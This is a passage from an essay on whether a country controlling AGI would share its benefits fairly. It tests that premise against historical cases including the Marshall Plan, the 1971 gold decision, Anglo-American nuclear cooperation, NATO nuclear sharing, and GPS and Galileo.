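David Lake, an American political scientist, describes an exchange of protection for authority. The weaker state gives up some control over its foreign or economic policy, and in return the stronger state defends it and keeps order. Lake found that such weaker states spent less on their own armies. He thinks the stronger state has to keep showing that it won't abuse its position, because the weaker one can stop obeying. France did so in 1966, when President de Gaulle withdrew from NATO's military command and told American forces to leave, which they did. Two years later, Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia to stop a much milder act of independence. The American departure from France is probably the best single piece of evidence for American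 benevolence, but it counts as evidence because an ally tested the arrangement by withdrawing. A country could test an AGI project the same way only if it could manage without the project afterwards.

"The Benevolent Empire" (1998), an essay by the American foreign-policy writer Robert Kagan, comes closest to the benevolent-hegemon defense. Kagan argued that American dominance was better for most of the world than any realistic alternative. He thought Americans tended to see their own interests as tied to other people's, though he did not think they were selfless. His case rests largely on comparing the United States with other possible hegemons, so it has little bearing on a coalition in which the Americans share control.

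The remaining account makes the hegemon less important. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, asked why self-interested states would want common rules. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he answered that rules let governments know what to expect of each other and make agreements easier to reach. States therefore have reasons to keep the rules after the hegemon that set them up has weakened, and keeping rules is easier than creating them. His evidence was that cooperation on trade and money largely survived the 1970s, when the United States seemed to be in decline.

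The economic historian Brad DeLong, a former student of Kindleberger's, disputes that evidence. *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony* argues that the American capacity to lead was rising when Keohane wrote, and fell below its 1970s level only after Donald Trump's election in 2016. If DeLong is right, cooperation had not yet outlasted hegemony, and the test of whether it could began much later. His essay is a polemic against Trump, but one can accept his point about the 1970s without accepting his view that American hegemony is now over.

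### The Marshall Plan

Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan, mostly as grants. The total was nearly 5 percent of US output in 1948, and the aid averaged a little over 1 percent of output a year. The same annual share of today's output would be around $350 billion.

The Marshall Plan's direct effect on growth was smaller than its reputation suggests. Aid averaged roughly 2.5 percent of the recipients' national income, and part of it paid for food and fuel. Even if all of it had gone into additional investment, and every dollar invested had raised yearly output by 30 cents, growth would have been only 0.75 percentage points a year higher. Western Europe was growing several times faster than that. The British historian Alan Milward argued that the recovery was already under way before the plan began. In the early 1990s, DeLong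 and Barry Eichengreen agreed that the money was too little to explain the boom, but thought the conditions attached to it mattered a lot because they pushed governments toward balanced budgets, fewer price controls and freer trade.

This complicates premise 1. Europeans credited the United States with results that were mostly their own work, so their approval was only a rough guide to what the United States had delivered. And if DeLong and Eichengreen are right, the most useful part of the Marshall Plan was American interference in European policy, which is what would worry a republican such as Pettit.

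The European recipients of Marshall Plan aid helped to divide it. Secretary of State George Marshall said in his June 1947 speech that the Europeans should draw up the programme themselves. They set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, whose members examined one another's plans and recommended how to split the first year's aid. They quarrelled so badly over the second year's that they handed the task to two officials, the Belgian Jean-Charles Snoy and the Frenchman Robert Marjolin. Congress fixed the total and an American agency made the final allocations, but it largely followed the European proposals. Recipients needed American agreement before spending the local currency they earned by selling aid goods.

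Given Premise 4, we would expect this arrangement to cause delay and bickering, and it did. The aid still arrived, though, and the Americans had wanted the arrangement because they hoped it would teach European governments to cooperate. Those governments took part only in dividing a fixed sum, whereas controlling an AGI would involve much larger decisions and secrets worth stealing. But an AGI project could easily copy the arrangement for sharing benefits, by letting the countries that receive the money or computing power decide among themselves how to divide it.

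Because Washington could withhold aid from individual countries, it could also use the aid as a threat. In March 1948, a month before an Italian election, Marshall warned that aid to Italy would stop if the Communists won. In 1949 American officials threatened to cut off aid to the Netherlands unless it stopped fighting Indonesia's independence movement, and the threat helped bring about the Dutch withdrawal. Most people today would approve of the second threat and have doubts about the first. In both cases, a government that depended on American money had to consider what Washington wanted before deciding a matter of its own.

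American self-interest played a large part in the Marshall Plan. Truman's officials presented it to Congress as a defense against communism, and Congress passed it weeks after the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The plan is good evidence that a hegemon facing a dangerous rival will spend heavily on its allies, but weaker evidence that a hegemon without such a rival would do the same.

### August 1971

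Under the monetary system that 44 countries designed at Bretton Woods in 1944, governments fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. The resulting stable exchange rates are the third item on Kindleberger's list. By 1971 foreign central banks held several times more dollars than the American gold stock could cover. To keep the promise, Washington would have had to slow its economy sharply.

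On 15 August 1971 President Nixon announced on television that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold. He had not consulted the allies, and the head of the IMF found out only shortly before the broadcast. Nixon also put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports, and lifted it in December after other countries agreed to raise the value of their currencies. His treasury secretary, John Connally, told European ministers that the dollar was "our currency, but it's your problem". By March 1973 the major currencies were floating.

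On 14 August 1971 a central bank with $1 billion had a claim on 28.6 million ounces of gold. After the December agreement raised the official price to $38 an ounce, the same dollars were worth 26.3 million ounces on paper, and the United States would not exchange them for gold. West Germany had special reason to feel cheated, because its central bank had promised in writing in 1967 not to convert its dollars into gold, while the two governments were negotiating over the cost of keeping American troops in Germany.

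The example of a good worth 100 fits this episode well, because the Americans stopped paying when the cost rose above what they themselves gained. Ikenberry's account fits less well, because the IMF's rules did not restrain the United States, which had helped to write them. The United States also broke an important promise to its allies during the Cold War, when it badly needed them, because keeping the promise had become too expensive.

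What Nixon did can reasonably be defended. The dollar was overvalued, Japan and others had resisted adjusting their currencies, and no government would accept a recession to defend a gold price. Floating rates have lasted for more than half a century, and many economists prefer them. Washington also kept its troops in Germany and its market mostly open, as Keohane would have predicted. Allies mainly lost the chance to have a say in the change and to prepare for it. Germany and Japan were rich and recovered quickly, but a poor country whose hospitals ran on American AGI would find a sudden change of terms much harder to absorb.

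### Charging for public goods

In April 2025 the chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers used Kindleberger's vocabulary to argue that other countries should pay. According to Miran (2025), in *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*, the United States provides two global public goods, a security umbrella and the dollar system, and both are costly to Americans. The first costs them taxes and puts their soldiers at risk. The second keeps the dollar so strong that American factories struggle to export. He suggested five ways for others to share the burden:

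1. accept American tariffs without retaliating;
2. open their markets and buy more American goods;
3. spend more on defense and buy more American weapons;
4. build factories in the United States;
5. "simply write checks to Treasury".

Miran wanted to keep the system. He said the best outcome was for America to continue providing peace and prosperity while others helped to pay. In the table, this is a move from the first row to the third, where the others contribute 15 and everyone still gains. American presidents had complained about their allies' contributions since the 1950s, so the demand wasn't new, and it isn't obviously unfair.

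The third row is hard to distinguish from the last. Miran admitted that foreign demand for dollars had kept American borrowing cheap, a benefit to set against the costs. He gave no figure for what the two goods cost the United States or what they are worth to other countries. Without those figures, a country facing a tariff can't tell whether it is paying a fair share or more than it gains. The United States would also be both sending the bill and deciding whether it was fair. Zhao Xijun, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that paying the Treasury directly would be like "collecting protection money on the streets". Brazilians or Indians could raise the same objection, though it might be more expected from a Chinese scholar.

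Miran also blurs the difference between public and excludable goods in his speech. American protection is partly excludable, because the United States can decline to defend a particular country, and that ability would make a demand for payment effective. AI access would be fully excludable. A government that had already listed five ways for allies to pay for goods it called public would probably want payment for AI as well, perhaps in trade concessions or votes at the United Nations. One official's speech doesn't bind later administrations, but premise 2 has to hold for them too, including any that agree with him.

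### Whether a state with AGI needs allies

During the Cold War, the United States relied on its allies for bases close to the Soviet Union, soldiers, markets, and cooperation in keeping advanced technology from Moscow. Premise 3 is the claim that the United States would go on delivering benefits when it no longer needed such help.

The most useful tool for thinking about the American-led order comes from trade. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) models a world where the largest economy chooses between following a system of rules and using its bargaining power. The leader can change over time, and rules are hard to restore once someone has abandoned them. In the model, a merely dominant leader does better in the short run by using its power. It may still keep the rules, because it expects to lose its lead one day and doesn't want to be at another country's mercy.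 This happens only if the leader is patient and the lead changes hands fairly often.

A simplified version shows how much the leader's choice depends on its chance of losing the lead. Suppose that by dropping the rules the leader gains 2 a year while it leads, but loses 4 a year forever once another country has taken over, and that it values next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's. Losing the lead without rules is then a loss of 80 (4 divided by 0.05), or 76 if it happens a year from now. The leader therefore gains by dropping the rules if the yearly chance of losing the lead is below 2 divided by 76, or about 2.6 percent. With a 5 percent chance, the expected loss is 3.8, so it keeps the rules. With a 1 percent chance, the expected loss is only 0.76, so it drops them. If the leader values next year at only 80 percent of this year, as a president facing re-election might, it keeps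 the rules only if the yearly chance of losing the lead is above 12.5 percent.

AGI could greatly lower that chance. If it lets the leader improve its systems faster than anyone else can, Americans might reasonably expect to stay ahead indefinitely. Ikenberry's bargain has the same weakness, since the victor in his account accepts limits partly because it expects to be weaker later.

Defenders have a good reply in the same model. Carvalho and colleagues distinguish a merely dominant country from a true hegemon, which is so much larger than the rest that small countries fear exploitation and won't trade with it unless rules protect them. Without rules the hegemon would lose their trade, so it prefers rules and always keeps the ones it inherits. On this view, the recent American turn away from trade rules is a result of lost hegemony, and AGI might reverse it by making the United States a hegemon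 again.

This works only if small countries can stay away and the hegemon would miss them. Both conditions are doubtful with AGI. Staying away from the only source of the best medicine and software might be ruinous. The hegemon would also lose less, since AGI by definition does nearly all the work that foreigners could sell to the hegemon. Krasner argued in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) that the economic benefits of trade are generally smaller for a large country than for a small one. A country that could design and make almost anything at home would gain even less, though it would still want minerals and would need allies' chip factories until it could replace them.

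The years after the Soviet collapse in 1991 come closest to testing whether American generosity depended on the Soviet threat, because the United States then needed its allies much less. The result was mixed. The United States helped to found the World Trade Organization in 1995, and in 2003 President Bush withdrew steel tariffs that the organisation had ruled illegal. But the European Union had threatened to retaliate, so it isn't clear that the ruling caused the withdrawal. In the same year he invaded Iraq against the wishes of France and Germany. From 2017 Washington blocked the appointment of judges to the trade organisation's appeals body, which stopped functioning in December 2019. Still, American generosity did not end with the Soviet threat, and much of the order lasted for another 25 years. Habit, law and a sense of decency probably explain some of this, and the trade model leaves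 out all three. Keeping the order also required fairly little of the United States, and other rich countries could still retaliate.

There are two better reasons to think a state with AGI would need others. One is that its lead might be short. If China were a year behind, the contest would resemble the Cold War, and the United States would want bases, intelligence and support much as it did in 1950. The other is that some dangers would arise abroad. To stop a foreign laboratory from releasing an engineered virus or training an uncontrollable AI, the United States would need the help of the host country's police and inspectors, or would have to use spies and force. Cooperation is usually cheaper and more reliable, though AGI might reduce that advantage by making surveillance easier.

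The first reason supports premise 3 only while the rivalry lasts, and allies would have to worry about both who won and how the winner behaved. The second reason lasts longer but supports a weaker conclusion. It gives the United States a motive to keep foreign governments cooperative on security, which it could do by sharing medicine and money or by threatening to withhold them. Both methods worked in the years of the Marshall Plan. A government deciding whether to rely on American AGI would want to know which method Washington would choose in 2050.

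## Nuclear protection without nuclear control

More than thirty countries now rely for protection on American nuclear weapons that they cannot fire themselves. If they could accept that for decades, foreigners might also accept protection from an AGI they don't control. But several of these countries worked hard to get a say in decisions about the weapons, and two built their own.

### How Britain lost its veto

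In September 1941 the British government became the first to decide to build an atomic bomb. As Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British were unenthusiastic because they believed they were ahead. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned him that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the world. Cherwell trusted the Americans but was "very much averse" to putting himself completely at their mercy. A year later the Americans had the Manhattan Project, Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and Washington was reluctant to let British scientists in.

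Churchill got Britain into the American bomb project on worse terms. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Atomic Archive reproduces, gave each country a veto over the other's use of the bomb and set up a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to supervise the work. But it let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war, and Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". That clause is a nearly pure example of relying on a hegemon's benevolence.

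The Americans asked for Britain's consent before they bombed Japan, and Britain formally gave it in July 1945, according to *Britain and Hiroshima* (2009). Nobody knows what would have happened if Britain had refused.

American promises to Britain did not last long after the war. In 1944 Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration would continue until both countries decided to end it, but he told nobody in his government. Truman signed a memorandum in November 1945 that promised "full and effective cooperation". When the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for help building plants, Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official (not the philosopher Richard Arneson), describes this exchange in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

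The US Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which banned exchanges with other countries even about industrial uses of atomic energy. The ban would last until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Quebec Agreement was still secret, and most members of Congress knew nothing about it. The Act cancelled the promise, which Congress had never made, within a year of the war's end. It lists world peace among its aims but puts American security first.

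Britain lost the consent clause in January 1948, when a new deal replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain was then receiving half of the newly mined uranium, more than it could use, while the American programme was short. According to Arneson, the deal gave the United States most of the ore and promised Britain information in nine areas. In practice the Americans shared less than the British wanted. That summer American bombers arrived in Britain with no agreed rule about when they could attack, which made the country a target in a war it could not prevent. When Attlee flew to Washington in December 1950, alarmed that Truman might use the bomb in Korea, Truman nearly promised to ask for British consent in future, but his secretary of state stopped him.

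Attlee's government had already decided, in January 1947, to build a British bomb. The UK government history article *What's the Context?* (2022) explains that Britain could not afford the project and that the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting where the decision was made. NATO did not exist yet, so Britain had no treaty that promised American protection. Foreign Secretary Bevin wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Britain tested one in October 1952 and soon decided to build a hydrogen bomb as well. According to Brown, the government hoped this bomb would restrain the Americans as well as deter the Soviet Union.

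The Americans became more forthcoming once Britain had weapons. In 1956 the US Air Force agreed to share some of its targeting plans as British nuclear bombers entered service. In October 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik shook American confidence, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan used the moment to propose pooling efforts. Congress changed the law in 1958 so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had made substantial progress on its own, a condition only Britain met.

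Cooperation has continued since. Britain now decides alone whether to fire its weapons, but it carries them on American-made missiles. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), from a group of arms-control experts, reports that the two countries have removed the expiry date on transfers of nuclear material. According to RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024), Malcolm Chalmers, a British defence analyst, welcomed this because a future American administration could no longer use renewal as leverage. Britain had worried about that leverage for decades, even though it was the closest American ally.

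The British case is awkward for both sides of the argument about AGI. Critics can point out that Washington broke its promises to a wartime partner as soon as it no longer needed British scientists. Defenders can point out that Fuchs's spying helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb by 1949, and that Donald Maclean, the diplomat who told the joint committee that Britain would build atomic weapons, was a Soviet agent. This espionage is the best historical support for premise 4, that foreign participation does more harm than good.

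### An offer to give up the bomb

The United States also offered to put atomic weapons under international control while it was the only country that had them. In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed that a United Nations agency should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. The agency would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the agency collapsed. MacAskill's plan to put half of an AGI project's computing power outside the United States has a similar purpose.

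Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had sent to the UN, presented a harsher version in June 1946. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then back out before giving up anything important. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

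The Soviet counter-proposal put disarmament before any serious system of inspection. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the Security Council veto would remain. In December 1946 ten countries on the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a refusal.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. By mid-1946 neither government was negotiating in earnest. Many American officials also saw little reason to hurry because they expected their monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

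A defender can fairly cite the offer as a sign of American good will, since few states have ever proposed to give up such an advantage. But the offer required other states to expose themselves first and trust the United States to disarm later. An AGI project that promised to share control once the danger had passed would require the same trust, and its promise would be harder to believe if its lead were growing.

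### Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower proposed a smaller bargain, Atoms for Peace, in a speech to the UN in December 1953. Aschenbrenner models his offer of AI benefits on it. The United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that agreed not to use it for weapons. In 1954 Congress relaxed the 1946 law to make this possible. Dozens of governments signed agreements and received research reactors, enriched fuel, scientific papers and training. In return they accepted inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, gradually took over.

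The recipients benefited from research reactors, which countries as different as Turkey, Pakistan and Congo used to train physicists and make medical isotopes. The larger promise was electricity for what Eisenhower called the "power-starved areas of the world", but the results were uneven. Japan, West Germany and South Korea, which could pay for power stations and run them, built large nuclear industries. In Africa, only South Africa has a working nuclear power station. Sharing a technology helps most where people already have the money and skills to use it. That could be true of AGI as well, although an AGI might supply much of the skill itself.

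Civilian help also brought some countries closer to a bomb. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the reactor's heavy water. India used plutonium from the reactor in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries with more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power stations rarely go on to build weapons, partly because they would lose foreign fuel and technology if caught. Both may be right, since assistance can make a bomb easier to build and give a country more to lose by building it.

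The United States showed in India how a supplier can use that dependence. In 1963 it promised thirty years of fuel for the power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 barring nuclear exports to countries that did not allow inspections of all their nuclear sites. India refused, and the shipments stopped. Congress had a good reason for the law, but it applied a new condition to an old contract. The station kept running because France took over the supply. A country that relied on the only AGI in the world would have no other supplier.

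The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the bargain general. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got a right to civilian technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, including the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognised. Other governments have largely kept their side of the bargain and still complain that the five haven't kept theirs.

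### New York for Paris

American protection rested on a threat to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked an ally. By the late 1950s Soviet missiles could reach American cities, and de Gaulle doubted that any American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris.

A threat can work even when people doubt it. Suppose a Soviet leader valued the capture of West Berlin at 10 and counted a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. Attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of American retaliation were below about 1 percent (10 divided by 1,010). Yet West Germans would hardly have felt safe with a 2 percent chance that the United States would retaliate. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, later wrote that deterring the Russians took 5 percent credibility and reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. Much of NATO's nuclear diplomacy aimed to close that gap.

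France responded by building its own nuclear arsenal, which it first tested in February 1960. When de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command in 1966, he wrote in his *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson* that France wanted to recover the "entire exercise of her sovereignty" over its territory, but would remain in the alliance and fight beside any ally that suffered an unprovoked attack. Johnson answered that this raised "grave questions" about the balance of responsibilities and benefits, but he did as de Gaulle asked. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, recalled in Prospect's *The way we were* that Johnson made him ask whether de Gaulle wanted the American cemeteries moved too.

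France lost little protection by leaving NATO's integrated command. A Soviet army would have had to cross West Germany, where American troops remained, to reach France. American protection was therefore close to a public good, because Washington could not easily protect West Germany without also protecting France. De Gaulle could defy the United States with little risk to French security, and he had his own nuclear weapons in case American protection failed. Access to an AGI would not give a country similar protection, because the United States could cut off one country without cutting off its neighbors.

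### Consultation instead of control

West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, so it could not do what France did. From 1960 the United States offered its allies a multilateral force. The best-known version would have had 25 ships, each with eight nuclear missiles and a crew from several countries. Allies would have helped pay for the ships, but nobody could have fired the missiles without American agreement. France was hostile, Britain wanted a different scheme, and the Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons. Disputes about sharing control of nuclear weapons stalled the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for almost three years, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025). President Johnson stopped pushing for the force at the end of 1964.

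Talking to the Germans mattered more than the ships. A declassified American study held by the National Security Archive found that German leaders had pressed less and less urgently for a share in the weapons themselves since the spring of 1965. This was partly because a new committee of defence ministers let them voice their concerns. The committee's work led to the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO set up in December 1966.

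According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)* (2026), the group at first had seven members at a time. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other allies took one-year turns in the rest until 1979. Now every ally except France belongs, whether or not it has nuclear weapons, and the group decides by consensus on policy, planning and exercises. An American chairs its senior advisory body. NATO says that its members keep political control of nuclear deterrence "at all times and under all circumstances", which overstates the allies' control. An ally can block a change in policy, but only the American president can order the use of American weapons. NATO's 1962 guidelines promised consultation only if time and circumstances permitted.

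Allies have had very different degrees of influence over an actual launch:

| Arrangement | Who could order use | What the ally could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943–48 | Either country, with the other's consent | American use against any third country |
| American Thor missiles in Britain, 1959–63 | Both governments together | The launch |
| Multilateral force, never built | Never settled, but not without Washington | Never settled |
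| American bombs for allied aircraft | The US president | To let its own pilots fly |
| American submarines and long-range missiles | The US president | Nothing |
| British and French arsenals | Each country's own leader | Any use |

Most allies settled for arrangements in the middle of this table or at the bottom of the American part. Their consent looks genuine, because elected governments of different parties renewed it for decades and the fear behind it came from the Soviet Union, not the United States. But hundreds of thousands of West Germans demonstrated against new American missiles in October 1983, a month before their parliament approved their deployment.

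The case also supports Ikenberry's view that allies accept a strong leader more readily when they have a voice. South Korea had no equivalent of the Nuclear Planning Group, and when Nixon withdrew a third of the American troops there in 1971, the South Korean government secretly began work on a bomb. It gave up a few years later, after Washington threatened the alliance. In 2023, when many South Koreans again favoured a national bomb, the two governments created a group to consult on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed in return that it would not build one.

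The years after 1991 give some support to Premise 3, the claim that generosity would outlast need. The United States withdrew most of its nuclear weapons from Europe when the Soviet threat vanished, but it kept its promise of protection and extended it to Poland, Estonia and others. The promise demanded little of the United States, however, because it would have kept a large arsenal for its own defence anyway. The old doubt about American protection has also returned. In 2025 Friedrich Merz, shortly before he became German chancellor, said he wanted to talk to France and Britain about nuclear protection. A NATO official has since insisted, in UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*, that the United States is "fully leaning in" to nuclear sharing.

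### A threat in reserve and a system in use

The nuclear comparison with AGI is strongest for deterrence, such as a promise to retaliate against a country that attacks with AI. Allies could plan for retaliation in a body like the Nuclear Planning Group, and the nuclear history suggests that many would accept American control of the final decision.

The nuclear precedent is much weaker for everyday use of an AGI. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, so no ally has had to live with an American decision to fire on its behalf. An AGI would be working in allied hospitals, banks and ministries every day. Defence ministers who meet occasionally can agree on a doctrine for an emergency that may never come, but they could not keep up with decisions about what the system refuses to do, whose requests it serves first and what it charges. Allies would need permanent staff with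 access to records of how the system behaved.

A promise of benefits also has to be far more reliable than a threat. Healey's 5 percent might have been enough to protect Paris, but a diagnostic system that worked 5 percent of the time would be useless. But foreigners could see every day whether the United States was keeping its word about AGI, whereas allies could test the nuclear promise only in a war. A defender could reasonably argue that this makes AGI safer to depend on, at least until a country has closed the offices and clinics that the system replaced.

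AGI may also be harder to monopolise than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while a trained model is a file that somebody could steal. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, that its science is more public than nuclear science was, and that inspectors would find it harder to monitor. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article from June 2026 in the Straits Times, also doubts that anyone can be sure of stopping others from copying advanced capabilities. It expects the United States to keep the best models, give allies the next best and sell the rest of the world a restricted version. A copied model would still need computing power to run, and the article estimates that America has perhaps fifteen times as much as Europe.

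Britain and France could also stop at a few hundred warheads. Once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more bombs add little, so a middle power could gain much independence without matching the superpowers. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further improvements in AI similarly stop being useful. In cyber conflict, as the Economist article points out, an attacker with the newer model may need to find only one weakness that the defender's model missed, but last year's model may be adequate for reading X-rays. A middle power with its own second-best AI might therefore free its hospitals from dependence on Washington but still need American help to protect its power grid.

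## GPS and Intelsat: shared benefits with and without votes

The United States led two satellite systems that much of the world came to rely on. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is free to everyone, and the American government alone controls it. Intelsat carried telephone calls and television between continents, charged for its services and gave member countries votes in proportion to their investment. Premise 4, that foreign participation has more drawbacks than benefits, suggests that GPS should have worked out better.

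### A free signal from one government

Each of the roughly thirty GPS satellites carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver compares signals from at least four satellites to calculate its own location. Because the receiver only picks up signals, an extra user adds no cost, and the United States can't block one driver in Lagos while serving the next. GPS is therefore close to a pure public good. President Reagan promised it to civilian aircraft in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course.

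American forces worried that enemies would use the GPS signal to aim weapons, so civilians received a deliberately inaccurate version until 2000. Under this policy, called Selective Availability, the satellites broadcast slightly wrong times, and only authorised military receivers could correct them. Light travels 100 metres in a third of a microsecond, so tiny timing errors caused large position errors. The journalist Ramon Lopez put civilian accuracy at about 100 metres under the policy and 10 metres or better without it. The policy hampered Americans too, and the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections so ships could navigate safely.

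President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of GPS signals from midnight on 1 May 2000 (Clinton 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). In 1996 he had promised to end it by 2006. His defense secretary recommended the change, partly because the military could now deny the signal in one region without degrading it everywhere. According to the government's own account, *Selective Availability*, it decided in 2007 to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature, which would make the change permanent. Foreign governments had no vote in these decisions. The United States improved a free worldwide service after its main rival had collapsed, which is good evidence for premise 2 and some evidence for premise 3.

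The United States also had its own reasons to provide GPS. O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, estimated that GPS brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion between 1984 and 2017, compared with using older technologies. They gave a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion and advised readers to treat the figure as a rough order of magnitude. They did not estimate the benefits abroad, which are probably also very large. If GPS had cost $2 billion a year, the total over those 34 years would have been $68 billion, about a twentieth of the American benefit. A self-interested hegemon would pay that for the domestic benefit alone. The owner of an AI model has less reason to be generous, partly because every answer uses computing power.

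O'Connor and colleagues also estimated that losing GPS for a month would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, and perhaps 50% more during the spring planting season. They found that GPS had brought shipping almost no net benefit, because sailors already had other ways to navigate, including a radio system called Loran. But the government switched Loran off in favour of GPS, so an outage would now seriously harm ports and endanger people in small boats. A free service can therefore make people depend on it even where it has brought them little benefit.

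### Why Europe built Galileo

By the late 1990s Europeans could use GPS for free, yet the European Commission wanted to spend billions on another system. Its proposal, *Galileo* (1999), described a problem of "both sovereignty and security" if Europe had no control over the systems that guided its ships and aircraft. The Commission also warned that a near-monopolist could change the service or start charging for it, and that Europe might be unable to build an alternative quickly. European companies would struggle to compete in a market that it thought could reach €40 billion by 2005. It had technical complaints as well, such as poor reception in cities and the far north.

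The Commission thought a joint system would in principle be the most cost-effective option if Europe got firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in controlling it. The United States would not share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons, but was willing to cooperate on technical matters. Russia offered nearly full partnership in a new system that would start from its own GLONASS. The Commission recommended an independent European system that would work alongside GPS and remain open to partners.

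AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) reported that Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defence ministers in December 2001 to warn that Galileo could put future NATO operations at risk. The planned European security signal would have overlapped with a new American military signal, so American forces could not have jammed Galileo in a war zone without also jamming their own signal. The letters went out just before European transport ministers met to discuss the project. Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* reproduces a note in which the Commission called the American move unjustified but thought that acceptable solutions were possible.

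The two sides reached an agreement in June 2004. The EU changed its signals so that each side could jam the other's in a war zone without harming its own. They also agreed on a common civilian signal, which made it easier for one receiver to use both systems. Europe got satellites that the United States couldn't switch off, although American forces could still block their signals locally.

Galileo took longer and cost more than planned. The Commission had estimated that it would cost €2.2 to €2.9 billion, with private investors paying part, and planners wanted it operating in 2008. Negotiations with a private consortium failed, and the European Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-road* (2007) asked governments to choose how to proceed. Taxpayers took over the bill. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, when press reports commonly put its cost at about €10 billion.

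### Distrust, jobs or insurance

Part of the motive was industrial policy. The Commission wanted European firms to win a share of a growing market, and it had an interest in promoting a large programme that it would help to run. While lobbying ministers in March 2002, it described GPS as "less advanced, less efficient and less reliable" than Galileo, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002). Britain and the Netherlands were reluctant, according to Agence Europe's *Commission threatens to give up Galileo project* (2001).

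Some Europeans objected to dependence itself. The end of Selective Availability made GPS about ten times more accurate overnight, which should have weakened the case for Galileo if they had cared only about the quality of the service. Yet months later, according to CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue*, the Commission still called European satellites "a prerequisite for the EU's independence" in satellite navigation. In December 2001 President Jacques Chirac warned that Europe risked becoming a "vassal" if it kept spending so much less on space than the United States, as Agence Europe (2001) reported. Pettit's account of domination would lead us to expect this complaint.

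But Chirac and the Commission did not deny that the United States had a right to run GPS. The Commission designed Galileo to be compatible with it, and Europeans went on using it. Insurance is probably the best explanation, since a company can keep a second supplier without thinking that the first has wronged it. Suppose that a GPS outage would cost Europe €1 billion a day, similar to the $1 billion a day that O'Connor and colleagues estimated for the United States, and that Galileo costs €1 billion a year. One month-long GPS outage every thirty years would then justify the expense, provided that Galileo kept working. These figures overstate the case for the original decision, because Europe depended on satellite navigation much less in 1999. GPS also serves as insurance for Galileo. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, most users hardly noticed, because their devices still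 had GPS.

Galileo was partly Europe's insurance against American decisions, such as new charges for GPS. Europe accepted that the United States was providing a good service but doubted that it would always do so on the same terms. Galileo is therefore better evidence of doubt about premise 3 than of a failure of premise 1.

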